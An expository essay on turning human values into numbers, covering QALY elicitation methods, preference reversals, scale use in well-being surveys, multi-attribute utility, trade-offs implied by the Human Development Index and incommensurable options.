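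Doubts about whether people have stable preferences make constructing a utility function more attractive. *Applying utility functions to humans considered harmful*, a LessWrong post, describes a psychological model called decision field theory. In this model, a person's attention shifts among the possible consequences of each option, and support for the options builds until one crosses a threshold. The choice can therefore depend on how long the person deliberates and what they happen to think about first. People tend to stick with the status quo under time pressure and are more likely to find the better option when they have more time. One commenter replied that simple utility functions still predict quite well how people respond to prices, and the post's author agreed that they can be useful as simplified models. But a function that predicts purchases does not necessarily measure how well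 anyone's life is going.

Defenders of the constructive view also have to explain what makes one welfare score better than another. If the purpose of a score is to help people's lives go well, its designers already need a view of what a good life involves, which is the original point of dispute. If the purpose is to settle disagreements by a procedure people can accept, a score could serve it while directing very little to the labourer who has stopped hoping for an education. Anyone who objects to that result is relying on a standard beyond the procedure.

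Each view seems right about part of the problem. A toothache hurts regardless of which index a health service adopts, so some of what goes into a welfare score can be discovered. There is less likely to be an existing answer to how many days of toothache would be as bad as losing a friend. A person who has never considered that comparison may form a view only when asked, and their answer may depend on how the question is worded.

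## How can one person's values be turned into numbers?

Nobody can measure directly how bad a toothache is, so anyone who wants a number for it has to ask people questions or watch what they choose. Health economists have had more practice at this than most, and an example makes their methods easier to follow. Ruth, an invented patient, is 60, has constant back pain that stops her walking far, and expects to live for ten more years.

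### Three questions about a bad back

A standard gamble scores states of health by the same method used for the three holidays. An interviewer asks Ruth to imagine an operation that gives her ten years in full health if it succeeds and kills her at once if it fails. Suppose she is indifferent between having the operation and living with the pain when the chance of success is 90%. She would then accept a 10% risk of death for a cure.

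A time trade-off involves no risk. The interviewer asks how many years in full health would be exactly as good as ten years with the pain, and Ruth says eight. Finally, the interviewer asks about her willingness to pay, and she says she would pay at most £4,000 a year to be free of the pain.

The gamble and the time trade-off each yield a QALY weight, a score for a state of health on a scale where being dead scores 0 and full health scores 1. Multiplying the weight by the number of years gives QALYs. Lipman, Brouwer and Attema (2019), in *QALYs without bias?*, set out the model behind both methods. The value of living T years in a state with weight U is U × L(T), where L(T) is the value of T years in full health. If Ruth is indifferent about the operation, then

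U × L(10) = 0.9 × L(10) + 0.1 × 0,

so U is 0.9, however she values the years. If she is indifferent between eight healthy years and ten painful ones, then

U × L(10) = L(8),

so U is L(8) divided by L(10). That comes to 0.8 if every year is worth the same to her.

According to the gamble, Ruth's ten years with back pain are worth 9 QALYs, so a cure would gain her one. According to the time trade-off, they are worth 8, so a cure would gain her two. A health service that pays a fixed amount per QALY would therefore pay twice as much for the same cure if it used the time trade-off. Her willingness to pay implies a price for a QALY rather than a weight. If the cure gains her 0.2 of a QALY each year, £4,000 works out at £20,000 per QALY, and if it gains her only 0.1, at £40,000.

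Each method relies on an unstated assumption. The time trade-off assumes that a distant year matters as much as the next one. If Ruth discounts future years at 5% a year, L(8)/L(10) is about 0.84, so the usual calculation makes her pain look worse than she finds it. The length of time in the question can matter too. In *The time horizon matters*, Matza, Boye and colleagues (2015) asked people in Britain to rate three states of osteoarthritis, once with ten years to live and once with the years each person expected to have left. Scores tended to be lower with the person's own life expectancy.

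The standard gamble assumes that Ruth takes the probabilities at face value and has no special dread of losing what she has. Suppose that losses count double for her. The cure would gain her 1 − U, death would cost her U, and she is indifferent when 0.9 × (1 − U) = 2 × 0.1 × U. That makes U about 0.82 instead of 0.9, so her reluctance to gamble made the pain look milder than it is. Willingness to pay assumes that £4,000 means the same to a rich person as to a poor one. It also depends on how people are asked, since Attema, Krol and colleagues (2017), in *New findings from the time trade-off for income approach*, tried three procedures for finding out what people would pay for a QALY and got considerably different results.

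Lipman and his co-authors tested whether such distortions explain the gap between the two kinds of weight. They asked 99 students in Rotterdam to imagine falling ill at 50 with 20 years left to live. Two students refused to give up any years, which, taken literally, would mean that no illness in the study was worse than full health. For the other 97, a state with slight problems in walking and everyday activities had an average weight of 0.75 in the standard gamble and 0.665 in the time trade-off. For the worst state, the weights were 0.518 and 0.39.

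The researchers then used separate questions to measure how each student valued extra and lost years, weighted probabilities and reacted to losses. For the median student, losses counted twice as much as gains. After the researchers corrected for these factors, the weights for the mild state were 0.506 and 0.492, and the differences between the methods were no longer statistically significant for any state.

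This result supports their explanation, but it doesn't show that the corrected weights are right, because two methods can agree when they share an error. A weight of about 0.5 means that two years with slight difficulty in walking are worth only one healthy year, which is hard to believe. The official Dutch weight for the same state is 0.876. The correction also worked less well when the researchers fitted standard curves to the students' answers instead of using the answers directly, and a gap of about 0.1 remained.

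### Inferring values from real choices

An economist who distrusts imaginary operations can study what people actually do. Suppose commuters choose between a cheap, slow bus and a dear, fast train. Different people choose differently, and the same person may take the bus on Monday and the train on Tuesday, so the usual model predicts only the chance of each choice. In its simplest form,

chance of taking the train = 1 / (1 + e^−(u(train) − u(bus))).

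If 73% of commuters take the train, the difference in utility is about 1. The unit comes from the influences the model leaves out, such as rain or a dislike of crowds. If these affect people's choices more, the same preference for the train gives a smaller number.

The unit of utility cancels when we divide the effect of one feature of a choice by the effect of another. If a minute saved adds 0.05 to the utility of a journey and each pound of fare subtracts 0.25, a minute is worth 20p and an hour £12. Researchers use ratios like this to value things that have no price, such as time, quiet streets and safety at work.

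However, a choice depends on beliefs as well as values. Suppose Ruth turns down a real operation with a 5% risk of death. On the simplest reading, her QALY weight for living with the pain must be above 0.95, because at any lower weight the operation would be worth the risk. But if she thought the risk was 20%, her refusal shows only that the weight is above 0.8. And if she refused because nobody could look after her husband while she recovered, it shows very little about how bad her back pain is. Researchers keep using surveys, despite their problems, because surveys can hold these beliefs and circumstances fixed.

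### When the answer depends on the question

In 1971 the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic reported that people's choices between bets often contradict the prices they put on them. In a typical experiment, participants choose between a safe bet, with an 8 in 9 chance of winning $4, and a long shot, with a 1 in 9 chance of winning $40. They also state the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. In one study with these bets, 71% chose the safe bet but 67% put a higher price on the long shot. So at least 38% of the participants showed what psychologists call a preference reversal, ranking the bets one way when choosing and the other way when pricing.

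Lichtenstein and Slovic found the same pattern among gamblers playing with their own money in a Las Vegas casino. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott tried to discredit the finding with real payments and tighter controls, but confirmed it in 1979. Slovic, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman later traced only about a tenth of the reversals to circular preferences. The main cause was that people overpriced the long shot, probably because people who have to answer in dollars focus more on the $40 than on the odds. Something similar may happen in health surveys, where people answer one question in years and another in percentages.

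People also tend to demand much more to give something up than they would pay to get it, as with the students and their coffee mugs. The gap is often larger for goods that people don't normally trade. In a survey from the early 1970s, American duck hunters said they would pay an average of $247 to preserve a habitat for ducks, but would want $1,044 to accept its loss. A 2002 review of 45 studies found that the amount people demanded was, on average, about seven times the amount they would pay, with the smallest gaps for ordinary goods.

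Some gap is reasonable, since people can pay only what they have but can ask for any amount. That limit hardly explains a gap for a mug. Because of the gap, Ruth could give very different values for the same ten years depending on whether she is asked what she would pay to lose her back pain or what she would accept to put up with it.

A third problem is scope insensitivity, where people value a small amount of a good about as much as a large one. In the best-known example, from the early 1990s, the economist William Desvousges and his colleagues asked shoppers at two malls how much their households would pay for nets to stop migrating birds from dying in uncovered ponds of waste oil. One group read that the nets would save 2,000 birds a year, another group 20,000 and another 200,000. The average answers were $80, $78 and $88. Saving a hundred times as many birds raised the average answer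 by a tenth, so the implied value of a bird fell from 4 cents to less than a twentieth of a cent.

The Congressional Research Service's *Natural Resources*, a report for American lawmakers, lists the study among the empirical criticisms of this kind of survey. Defenders of the surveys reply that the questionnaires also described the birds as well under 1%, under 1% and about 2% of the population, so a shopper who thought in percentages saw little difference. Each shopper also read only one of the figures, with nothing to compare it with. Most later surveys designed to test for scope did find that people pay more for a larger benefit. But the increase can be very small, and a modeller who wants to multiply a value per bird by a number of birds needs payments to rise roughly in line with the numbers. Kahneman's explanation was that shoppers put a price on how they felt when they pictured a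 single bird soaked in oil, and the number of birds has almost no effect on that picture.

### Noisy signs of a value, or values made up on the spot?

This evidence could mean that people have fairly stable values but report them badly, because strange questions confuse them, and that they get better with practice. Some experiments fit this interpretation well. In 2005 Charles Plott and Kathryn Zeiler gave participants training, practice rounds and anonymity before asking them to buy or sell mugs, and found no significant gap between buying and selling prices. The economist John List gave people at a sports card show one of two souvenirs and offered to swap it for the other. Nearly half of the professional dealers swapped, as we would expect if the souvenir they received first made no difference, but fewer than a quarter of the ordinary visitors did.

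Slovic drew a different conclusion, arguing in a 1995 paper that people often construct their preferences while answering, from whatever the question brings to mind. On this view the shoppers had no price for 20,000 birds before someone asked for one. The most striking evidence comes from an experiment by Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec. They asked American business students to write down the last two digits of their social security number, say whether they would pay that many dollars for various products, and then state the most they would pay. The fifth of students with the highest digits offered an average of $56 for a cordless keyboard, and the fifth with the lowest offered $16. Yet the students agreed that the keyboard was worth more than a trackball. They seemed to know which product they preferred without knowing how many dollars either was worth. Later attempts to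 reproduce the effect have often found it much weaker, so the size of the gap is in doubt.

Neither reading seems right for all goods. Stable values are most plausible for goods that people know well and trade often, as card dealers do with cards. Unfortunately, modellers need surveys mainly for unfamiliar or rarely traded goods, because goods like groceries already have market prices.

If Ruth's answers are noisy signs of a stable value, a modeller should ask her more questions, perhaps twenty, and average the results to reduce random error. Averaging won't remove a bias that always runs in the same direction, such as the overpricing of long shots, so the modeller also needs a theory of the bias and a way to correct for it, as in the Rotterdam experiment. Lipman, Attema and Versteegh (2022), in *Correcting for discounting and loss aversion in composite time trade‐off*, have since tried such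 corrections with 150 members of the general public and with health states that people consider worse than death.

If Ruth constructs her answers, there may be no true weight to find once the modeller removes the biases. The choice of question then helps determine the value, and the modeller has to defend that choice. Slovic, Lichtenstein and the decision researcher Robin Gregory compared the interviewer to an architect who helps people build a value they can defend, rather than an archaeologist who digs up an existing one. This takes longer than a questionnaire because the interviewer breaks the question into parts, supplies the facts, and lets people see what their answers imply.

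Some advice holds on both readings. The interviewer could tell Ruth that one of her answers makes a cure worth one healthy year and the other makes it worth two, and ask whether she wants to change either. If she settles on 0.85, that is either a better estimate of what she already thought or a new judgement made knowing what her answers imply. If she stands by both answers, the modeller should run the calculation with 0.8 and with 0.9 and see whether the decision changes. If the treatment is good value at either weight, nobody needs to find out which is correct.

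### What does 7 out of 10 mean?

In a typical life satisfaction survey, people rate how satisfied they are with their lives nowadays, from 0 for "not at all" to 10 for "completely". They don't have to consider bets, prices or imaginary operations. Ruth says 6. The method is quick and cheap, and her answer covers everything that matters to her, but the number depends on how she uses the scale.

Two people who are equally satisfied with their lives may give different ratings. One might reserve a 10 for a nearly perfect life, while another gives a 10 to any life without serious complaints. Some people use the whole scale and others stay near the middle. Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2023), in *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being*, measured these habits with calibration questions, which should have the same answer for everyone. For example, they asked 3,358 people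 to rate the darkness of a circle on a slider from 0 to 100. The results suggested that two figures describe each person's habits fairly well: how far their ratings are above or below the average person's, and how widely their ratings are spread.

Suppose the average respondent rates one circle 40 and a darker one 80, but Ruth rates them 50 and 70. Each of her ratings is half the average respondent's, plus 30. If she uses the scale in the same way for her life, her life satisfaction rating of 75 corresponds to a 90 from the average respondent. In practice, a handful of circles gives too noisy an estimate of how any one person uses the scale, so Benjamin and his colleagues correct averages and other statistics for groups.

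The correction made little difference to how life satisfaction varies with age, income and similar characteristics, but it changed several of the results for anxiety. Its largest effect was on inequality, where adjusting for differences in scale use and for random error in the answers cut the measured variation in well-being between people by more than half. The researchers estimate that habits common to all kinds of question account for about three fifths of the differences in scale use. Questions about circles can't detect the rest, such as a reluctance to sound smug about one's own life. Questions about short descriptions of imaginary people's lives could detect these differences, but respondents may fill in the missing details differently.

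Even if everyone used the scale in the same way, its steps might be uneven. Imagine a village where everyone is "pretty happy" and another where half the people are "very happy" and half "not too happy". If we score the answers 1, 2 and 3, the villages tie. But the first village is happier on average if the step from "not too happy" to "pretty happy" is the larger one, and the second is happier if the upper step is larger. Bond and Lang (2019), in *The sad truth about happiness scales*, showed that such answers almost never establish which of two groups is happier on average unless researchers make strong assumptions about how happiness is distributed. Their empirical companion paper, *The Sad Truth About Happiness Scales* (2018), reverses nine well-known findings, including those on marriage, disability and middle age, by stretching one end of the scale. Wherever the data allowed a test,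 Bond and Lang also rejected the assumption that different groups report their happiness in the same way.

Kaiser and Vendrik (2020), in *How Threatening Are Transformations of Happiness Scales to Subjective Wellbeing Research?*, reply that a reversal can be possible without being plausible. One of their examples is the finding that Americans did not become happier as the country grew richer between 1973 and 2006. The share of "very happy" people fell, and the share of "not too happy" people fell by about half as much. With scores of 1, 2 and 3, average happiness falls slightly. It rises if the gap between the bottom two scores is more than 2.11 times the gap between the top two, but no spacing of the three scores makes the rise statistically significant. Bond and Lang get a significant rise because their method also lets happiness vary among people who give the same answer, which Kaiser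 and Vendrik consider speculative. In German data, Kaiser and Vendrik found reversals to be impossible or implausible for almost all the standard characteristics they examined.

This dispute depends on how people space the numbers, and Kaiser and Lepinteur (2025), in *Measuring the Unmeasurable?*, asked them. After rating their life satisfaction from 0 to 10, 1,127 people in Britain and the United States moved sliders along a line to show how far apart they had taken the numbers to be. Kaiser and Lepinteur scored the unevenness of the gaps from 0 (equal steps) to 1 (a single jump). The average was about 0.17 among people who passed the checks on attention and understanding, and roughly a third said they had meant the steps to be equal. People may not know how they use a scale, but a less direct test gave a similar result. When respondents rated their own height from 0 to 10 and then stated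 it in ordinary units, the unevenness was about 0.14.

The two researchers reanalysed 73 published papers on well-being, with more than 28,000 estimates. Changing the spacing of the scale could reverse the direction of about 60% of these estimates, but only 25% if the spacing is no more uneven than the spacing people themselves use. Almost none of the papers' statistically significant main results could be reversed within that limit. So we can usually trust a survey that finds unemployment makes people less satisfied. The relative sizes of effects are much less reliable. Even mildly uneven spacing can substantially change the estimate of how much extra income would make up for losing a job, and modellers usually need that kind of ratio.

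Equal increases in life satisfaction may also differ in value. Cooper, Fredrich and colleagues (2025), in *Individual utilities of life satisfaction reveal inequality aversion unrelated to political alignment*, combined the life satisfaction scale with the standard gamble. They described five imaginary lives to 300 British adults, from someone who loves their job and plays sport almost every day to someone who is lonely and too ill to work. Participants rated each life from 0 to 10 and chose between having one life for certain and gambling on a better or worse one. For most of them, a point near the bottom of the scale was worth more than a point near the top. Fear of losing may explain part of this, as in Ruth's gamble. But someone with these preferences would rather have a life at 6 for certain than an even chance of 4 or 8, while a planner who averages the scores would treat the two as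 equally good.

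## How can health, income, freedom and other goods be put on one scale?

A life satisfaction score reflects everything that matters to a person, but it doesn't show how much health, income or anything else contributes. Someone choosing between better health and higher income needs to compare the two directly. The usual method is multi-attribute utility, in which you score each good, multiply each score by a weight, and add the results. Decision analysts call the goods "attributes".

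The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* describes a person choosing between a small central flat for £800 a month and a larger suburban one for £600. The central flat gets +2 for location, −1 for size and −3 for cost, a total of −2. The suburban flat gets −2, +3 and −1, a total of 0, so it wins. If the person also lists a short commute and the chance to get up later, each worth +1 for the central flat and −1 for the suburban one, the totals become 0 and −2. The central flat now wins because the person has counted location three times.

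*Constructing Multiattribute Utility Functions for Decision Analysis* (Abbas, 2010) avoids double counting by separating attributes that matter directly from those that matter only through something else. A house buyer who scores total cost should not also score maintenance costs, because the total already includes them. But a buyer who would take pride in a house that is cheap to maintain also values low maintenance costs directly, and can score them separately.

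### When is it legitimate to add?

Adding up the values of the attributes also requires the person's preferences to be separable, even if the list has no duplicates. The textbook distinguishes a weak and a strong version of this condition. Under weak separability, a preference between two options that differ in one attribute doesn't depend on the other attributes. For example, someone who prefers a rent of £400 to £500 does so whatever the flat's size and location. Strong separability extends this to options that differ in several attributes.

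Suppose someone prefers a central flat of 50 square metres to a beach flat of 40 when both cost £500 a month, but prefers the beach flat when both cost £400. This violates strong separability, and no set of scores can reproduce it. Because the rent is equal in each comparison, its score cancels out. The same size and location scores would then have to add up to more for the central flat at £500 and more for the beach flat at £400.

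In 1960 the economist Gérard Debreu proved that strong separability is essentially all that is needed to add scores across attributes. If a person's preferences are complete and transitive, and at least three attributes matter to them, then some set of attribute scores adds up to totals that match their ranking if and only if their preferences are strongly separable. With only two attributes, a different condition has to hold. If the attributes vary finely enough, the totals also form an interval scale, without anyone having to ask the person about gambles.

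Health and income violate even the weak condition. Most people would rather have $100,000 a year than $20,000, but income makes no difference to someone who is dead. If health and income each have a weight of one half, a dead person with the highest income scores 0.5, the same as a perfectly healthy person with the lowest income.

For such cases, Abbas describes a function that multiplies goods instead of adding them. In its simplest form, it is consumption in dollars times health, where health runs from 0 for death to 1 for the person's current state. The product is zero at death, whatever the level of consumption. If health falls from 1 to 0.8, consumption must rise by 25% to make up for it, which is $5,000 for someone who consumes $20,000 a year and $50,000 for someone who consumes $200,000.

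As long as both numbers are above zero, this product gives the same ranking as the sum log(consumption) + log(health), because that sum is the product's logarithm. Many apparent failures of adding come from using straight-line scores. Abbas points out that the wealth a person would need in return for losing some of their air depends on how much air they have left. Adding straight-line scores can't represent that, but adding can if the score for air falls more and more steeply as air runs out.

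Curved scores don't help someone who wants four friends to be equally happy. This person prefers happiness levels of 2, 2, 2 and 2 to 2, 2, 2 and 8, but also prefers 8, 8, 8 and 8 to 8, 8, 8 and 2. Raising the fourth friend from 2 to 8 is therefore bad when the others are at 2 and good when they are at 8. The textbook suggests that when separability fails, the list may have left out something the person fundamentally wants, which here is equality. We could add equality as a fifth attribute, but changing one friend's happiness while holding the others' fixed would also change equality, so the separability test would be hard to apply.

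Gambles add a further requirement. Suppose a person's attitude to gambles over health does not depend on their income, and their attitude to gambles over income does not depend on their health. If u₁ and u₂ are the utilities of health and income, each running from 0 to 1, the overall utility must have the form

U = k₁u₁ + k₂u₂ + (1 − k₁ − k₂)u₁u₂.

Here k₁ is the utility of the best health with the worst income, and k₂ is the utility of the best income with the worst health. Simple adding is correct only if k₁ and k₂ sum to 1, which makes the last term zero. To test this, we can offer the person two coin tosses. The first gives the best of both goods or the worst of both, and its expected utility is 0.5. The second gives the best health with the worst income or the reverse, and its expected utility is half of k₁ + k₂. If the person prefers one toss to the other, simple adding is wrong for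 them. Someone who thinks money is little use without health will prefer the first toss, while someone who most wants to avoid having neither will prefer the second.

### Why do weights need ranges?

Suppose a person has two job offers. One pays $60,000 a year with 10 minutes of commuting a day, and the other pays $70,000 with 60 minutes. The person scores salary and commuting from 0 for the worst on offer to 1 for the best, and gives each a weight of 0.5. Both jobs then score 0.5.

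These weights imply a price for time. The salaries span $10,000, so an extra dollar adds 0.5/10,000, or 0.00005, to a job's score. The commutes span 50 minutes, so an extra minute subtracts 0.5/50, or 0.01. An extra minute of daily commuting therefore lowers the score as much as losing $200 of annual salary. Over 240 working days, a minute a day comes to four hours, so the implied price is $50 an hour.

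Now suppose a third offer arrives, paying $20,000 with 60 minutes of commuting. Nobody would take it over the other two, but it widens the salary range to $50,000. If the weights stay at 0.5, an extra dollar adds only 0.00001 to the score, and a minute of commuting counts as much as $1,000 of salary a year, or $250 an hour. The $60,000 job now scores 0.9 and the $70,000 job still scores 0.5, so the third offer has broken the tie between them even though the person's values have not changed.

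A weight represents the value of going from the bottom of a range to the top, and that improvement is usually more valuable when the range is wider. So saying that salary and commuting are equally important is meaningless unless we know the range of each.

Swing weighting builds the ranges into the question. An analyst asks the person to imagine a job with the worst salary and the worst commute on offer, and to choose which of the two to raise to its best level. Suppose the person chooses the extra $10,000. That improvement gets 100 points, and the person then says how valuable the shorter commute would be by comparison. If the answer is 30, the weights are 100/130 and 30/130, or about 0.77 and 0.23, and a minute costs $60. If the salary range grows to $50,000, the same person should give the shorter commute only 6 points, and a minute still costs $60. (This assumes that each extra dollar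 is worth the same. With a curved score for salary, the price of a minute would depend on what the job pays.)

In 1993, Rüdiger von Nitzsch and Martin Weber found that people often adjust their weights too little when the range changes. A simple safeguard is to work out the exchange rate the weights imply and ask people directly whether they accept it. For example, someone who is happy with equal weights may be surprised to learn that they value their time at $250 an hour.

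### The price of a year of life in the Human Development Index

The designers of a published index can also set exchange rates without stating them. The Human Development Index (HDI), which the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) has produced since 1990, combines a country's life expectancy, education and income per person into a single score. Until 2010, UNDP took the ordinary average of the three component scores. It then switched to the geometric mean, the cube root of their product, which makes it harder for a country to offset a very low score in one component with a high score in another.

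In *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index* (2011), the economist Martin Ravallion used the new formula to calculate how much extra annual income per person would keep a country's HDI the same if life expectancy fell by one year. The answer was $0.51 in Zimbabwe, $5.51 in Liberia and about $9,000 in the richest countries. A policy that raised Zimbabwe's average income by 52 cents and cut life expectancy by a year would therefore have counted as progress. The implied value of a year of life was over 17,000 times as high in the richest country as in the poorest, although average income was only 460 times as high.

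The formula behind these figures is fairly simple. For small changes, the geometric mean stays the same if one score rises by the same percentage as another falls. The life expectancy score is proportional to the number of years above 20, and the income score is proportional to the logarithm of income divided by a floor. For a country with average income Y, this gives

value of a year = Y × ln(Y / floor) / (life expectancy − 20).

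In the 2010 Human Development Index, Zimbabwe had an income of $176 per person and a life expectancy of 47, and the income floor was $163. The formula values an extra year of life expectancy there at about 50 cents of income per person. With a floor of $100, the value would have been about $3.70, so it depends heavily on the income floor UNDP chose. Under the index's old averaging method, a year of life was worth the same share of income in every country, about a tenth with the limits UNDP used in the mid-2000s.

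A dollar matters more in poor countries, so a low dollar figure alone does not show that the index neglects longevity there. But Ravallion (2010), in *Human Development Index Debate Round 2*, noted that the weight on longevity itself had also fallen substantially in those countries. This is because the index multiplies its scores, so when the income score is close to zero, an extra year of life adds very little to the product.

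Francisco Rodríguez, then head of research at the office that produces the index, rejected this reading in *What the New HDI tells us about Africa* (Rodríguez 2010). He replied that the HDI is not a utility function but a measure of capabilities, meaning what people are able to do and be, and that societies may value other things too. He argued that the large differences in the trade-offs show only that extra income does little for capabilities in rich countries. Ravallion asked why UNDP had changed the formula to fix the trade-offs if they don't matter.

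Ravallion has the stronger argument. Whatever the index measures, a country's score rises if it gains 52 cents per person and loses a year of life expectancy, so a government that wants a higher score has a reason to make that trade. Rodríguez is right that a capability index need not include everything people value, but UNDP still has to decide how much income makes up for a shorter life.

Researchers have struggled to agree on a replacement. Ravallion (2012), in *Troubling tradeoffs in the Human Development Index*, also found that the new formula valued extra schooling at many times its economic returns, and proposed an alternative. *The 'Troubling Tradeoffs' Paradox and a Resolution* finds that the indices Ravallion favours have more sensible trade-offs than the HDI but rank countries less sensibly. Anand (2018), in *Recasting Human Development Measures*, which UNDP itself published, concluded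 that the geometric version of the index has serious defects.

UNDP has kept the geometric mean but changed the limits. UNDP's *Human Development Report 2025 technical notes* (2025) set the income floor at $100 and use Benin as a worked example, with an income of $3,806 and a life expectancy of 60.8 years. Under the formula above, a year of life there is worth about $340, or 9% of income. In Kuwait, where UNDP's *Human Development Report 2025* (2025) gives an income of $56,612 and a life expectancy of 80.4 years, a year is worth about $5,900, or 10% of income. The gap between the two countries in the value of a year of life is now roughly in line with the gap in their incomes.

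The index also does not count income above $75,000 per person, a level that nine countries, including Norway and Qatar, exceeded in 2023. In those countries, extra income cannot make up for a fall in the life expectancy score. Ravallion's figure for Qatar in 2010 was $8,800 a year. The 2026 report adds indices for natural hazards and for people's relationship with nature, but according to Reuters' *UN report shows historic low in progress on human development*, the HDI still covers health, education and income.

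### Goods on different types of scale

UNDP can multiply its three scores because it gave each a zero. It set the zero for life expectancy at 20 years because no country in the twentieth century had a lower figure. Many goods have no obvious zero, and for some, such as freedom, we may only be able to say that one country has more than another. In *Multidimensional Concepts and Disparate Scale Types*, Hedden and Nebel (2024) suggest that even a single person's welfare may combine pleasure on a ratio scale, satisfied preferences on an interval scale and the contemplation of beauty on an ordinal scale.

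In papers published from 1996 onwards, Anna Khmelnitskaya proved that several reasonable-looking requirements together make it impossible to combine such goods. In the version that Hedden and Nebel discuss, there are at least three options to rank, and the goods fall into two or more groups. The goods within each group share an ordinal, interval or ratio scale, and nobody can compare goods in different groups directly. We want a rule that turns the scores into a complete and transitive ranking of the options, and the theorem assumes that:

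- the rule works for any set of scores;
- two options with the same score on every good rank equally;
- the ranking of two options depends only on their own scores;
- an option that scores higher on every good ranks higher overall;
- if one option ranks above another, sufficiently small changes in their scores do not alter that;
- converting the scores in any group to another permissible scale does not change the ranking.

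The conclusion is that a single group of goods decides the whole ranking, and the other goods make no difference.

Suppose we score countries for satisfaction on an interval scale and for freedom on an ordinal scale. Country X scores 2 for satisfaction and 1 for freedom, country Y scores 1 and 2, and our rule ranks X higher. On an interval scale, we may replace the satisfaction scores of 2 and 1 with 1.001 and 1. On an ordinal scale, we may replace the freedom scores of 1 and 2 with 1 and a million. The ranking must stay the same after these changes. Since it depends only on scores, it must also hold for any other pair of countries with the new scores. The slightest gain in satisfaction therefore outweighs any loss of freedom.

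If the rule ranks Y higher, the same reasoning gives freedom absolute priority. X and Y cannot tie, because every pair with the same pattern would then have to tie as well. A third country with scores of 3 and 1.5 would tie with Y, and therefore with X, even though it scores higher than X on both goods.

If satisfaction has absolute priority over freedom, freedom cannot even break ties. Suppose two countries are equally satisfied and the freer one ranks higher. Small changes cannot overturn a ranking, so the freer country would still rank higher after a small enough fall in its satisfaction. But the priority of satisfaction means that any fall would put it below the other country. To avoid this contradiction, the ranking cannot depend on freedom at all.

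We could give up the requirement about small changes. Freedom could then break ties, but a tiny gain in satisfaction would still outweigh any loss of freedom. Hedden and Nebel describe subtler rules in which no group always has priority, but under these rules the slightest fall in one score can outweigh enormous gains elsewhere.

Another way to avoid the impossibility is to drop the requirement that the rule work for any set of scores. The philosopher Susan Hurley argued in 1985 that an outcome's features determine its score on each value, so a rule doesn't need to cover scores the outcome could not have. Hedden and Nebel think this may be right for some concepts, but they point out that a similar impossibility arises even when the facts about each option are fixed, provided the options are varied enough and only their scores affect the ranking.

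They themselves reject the requirement about converting scales, and the two job offers show why. If every salary figure doubles, we may have only switched from dollars to half-dollars, which should not affect anyone's choice. Or every job may now pay twice as much, so that the longer commute brings an extra $20,000 instead of $10,000. Someone who was torn between the jobs would then have good reason to take the one with the longer commute. Khmelnitskaya's framework contains only the numbers, so it cannot distinguish these cases, and any rule in it that ignores a change of unit must also ignore a real pay rise.

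Hedden and Nebel add that two of the theorem's assumptions are plausible only on conflicting interpretations of the scores. It makes sense for the ranking of two options to depend only on their scores if the same number always stands for the same amount. But the requirement about converting scales makes sense only if the same number can stand for different amounts.

Hedden and Nebel therefore replace the numbers with the things the numbers represent. These may be dimensioned quantities, such as $10,000 or 50 minutes, or degrees of a good that we can only rank. Changing the unit doesn't change any of these. The old requirement would then mean that certain real changes in the goods can never affect the ranking, and there is little reason to accept that in general. One could still defend the requirement by arguing that we could never detect such changes, or that they are not genuine changes.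 Hedden and Nebel reply that these claims are far more contentious than the idea that units don't matter.

Without that requirement, many rules satisfy the others. Hedden and Nebel give an example that uses a reference amount for a good on a ratio scale, a reference difference for a good on an interval scale, and one particular set of numbers for a good that we can only rank. Every good then becomes a plain number, and the rule adds these numbers. They use the rule only to show that goods on different types of scale can be combined without ignoring any of them, and do not recommend it.

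Their argument removes the obstacle, but we still have to find the exchange rates between goods. For salary and commuting, we can ask people how much extra pay they would accept for a longer commute. For freedom, someone has to decide how far apart different levels of freedom should be on the scale. Two analysts who agree on which countries are freer could still choose different numbers and get different overall rankings.

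### When neither option is better

Sometimes a person has no rate at which they would trade one good for another. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), the philosopher Joseph Raz called two options incommensurable when neither is better than the other and they are not equally good. Careers in law and as a clarinettist might be incommensurable for someone with a talent for both.

Raz also thought that refusing to trade certain goods is part of having them. Someone who would seriously consider selling a friendship, at any price, is not much of a friend. But people who would be insulted by such an offer still move away from their friends for better-paid work. A modeller can observe these choices, but they don't show that people think their friendships are worth a sum of money.

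The philosopher Ruth Chang has developed the best-known argument that two options can be neither better, worse nor equal, called the small-improvement argument. Suppose someone compares a career in law with one in music and, after careful thought, neither seems better. If the two were equally good, any improvement to one would make it better than the other. But if the law career paid another $1,000 a year, it would be better than the original law career without clearly being better than the music career. So the original careers were not equally good. If the argument is right, no single utility function can represent this person's view, because if it gave the two careers equal numbers, any increase in one number would rank that career above the other.

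The obvious objection is that one career is better, or the two are exactly equal, but the person can't tell. Chang replies that the same thing can happen where ignorance is a less plausible explanation, as when someone tastes a cup of coffee and a cup of tea and is asked which tastes better to them. Others, including the philosopher John Broome, attribute such cases to vagueness. "Better career" may have no precise boundary, just as no precise number of hairs separates bald people from everyone else. Hedden and Nebel favour the orthodox view that all comparisons of this kind are complete.

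Chang's own explanation is that the careers are on a par, a fourth way for two options to compare. To show that options on a par are comparable, she imagines a series of sculptors, each slightly better than the last, starting with a hopeless one who is clearly less creative than Mozart and ending with Michelangelo. If a single small improvement can't make two artists incomparable, Mozart and Michelangelo must be comparable, even if neither is more creative and they are not equally creative. The claim about small improvements is the weak point. A critic can reject it because similar reasoning seems to show that removing grains from a heap of sand one by one always leaves a heap.

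Economists can model these cases without settling what explains them. Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok showed in 2004 that if we drop the completeness axiom and keep suitable versions of the others, a set of utility functions represents a person's preferences among lotteries. The person prefers one lottery to another when it has higher expected utility under every function in the set. When the functions rank two lotteries differently, the person has no preference between them.

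Suppose the person with the job offers thinks that avoiding a minute of daily commuting is worth between $100 and $300 a year. The extra 50 minutes then cost between $5,000 and $15,000. The second job pays $10,000 more, so some functions rank it higher and others rank the first job higher. An extra $1,000 would not change that, as the small-improvement argument suggests. But if the second job paid $16,000 more than the first, every function would rank it higher.

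The model does not determine which job the person should take when the functions disagree. A common suggestion is that either choice is permissible, but a series of permissible choices can leave the person worse off. They could give up a $71,000 version of the second job for the first job, then give up the first job for the original $70,000 version. Each swap is permissible, yet they end up earning $1,000 a year less with the same commute. To avoid this, they have to take their earlier choices into account or stick to one utility function, and the set provides no basis for choosing which function.

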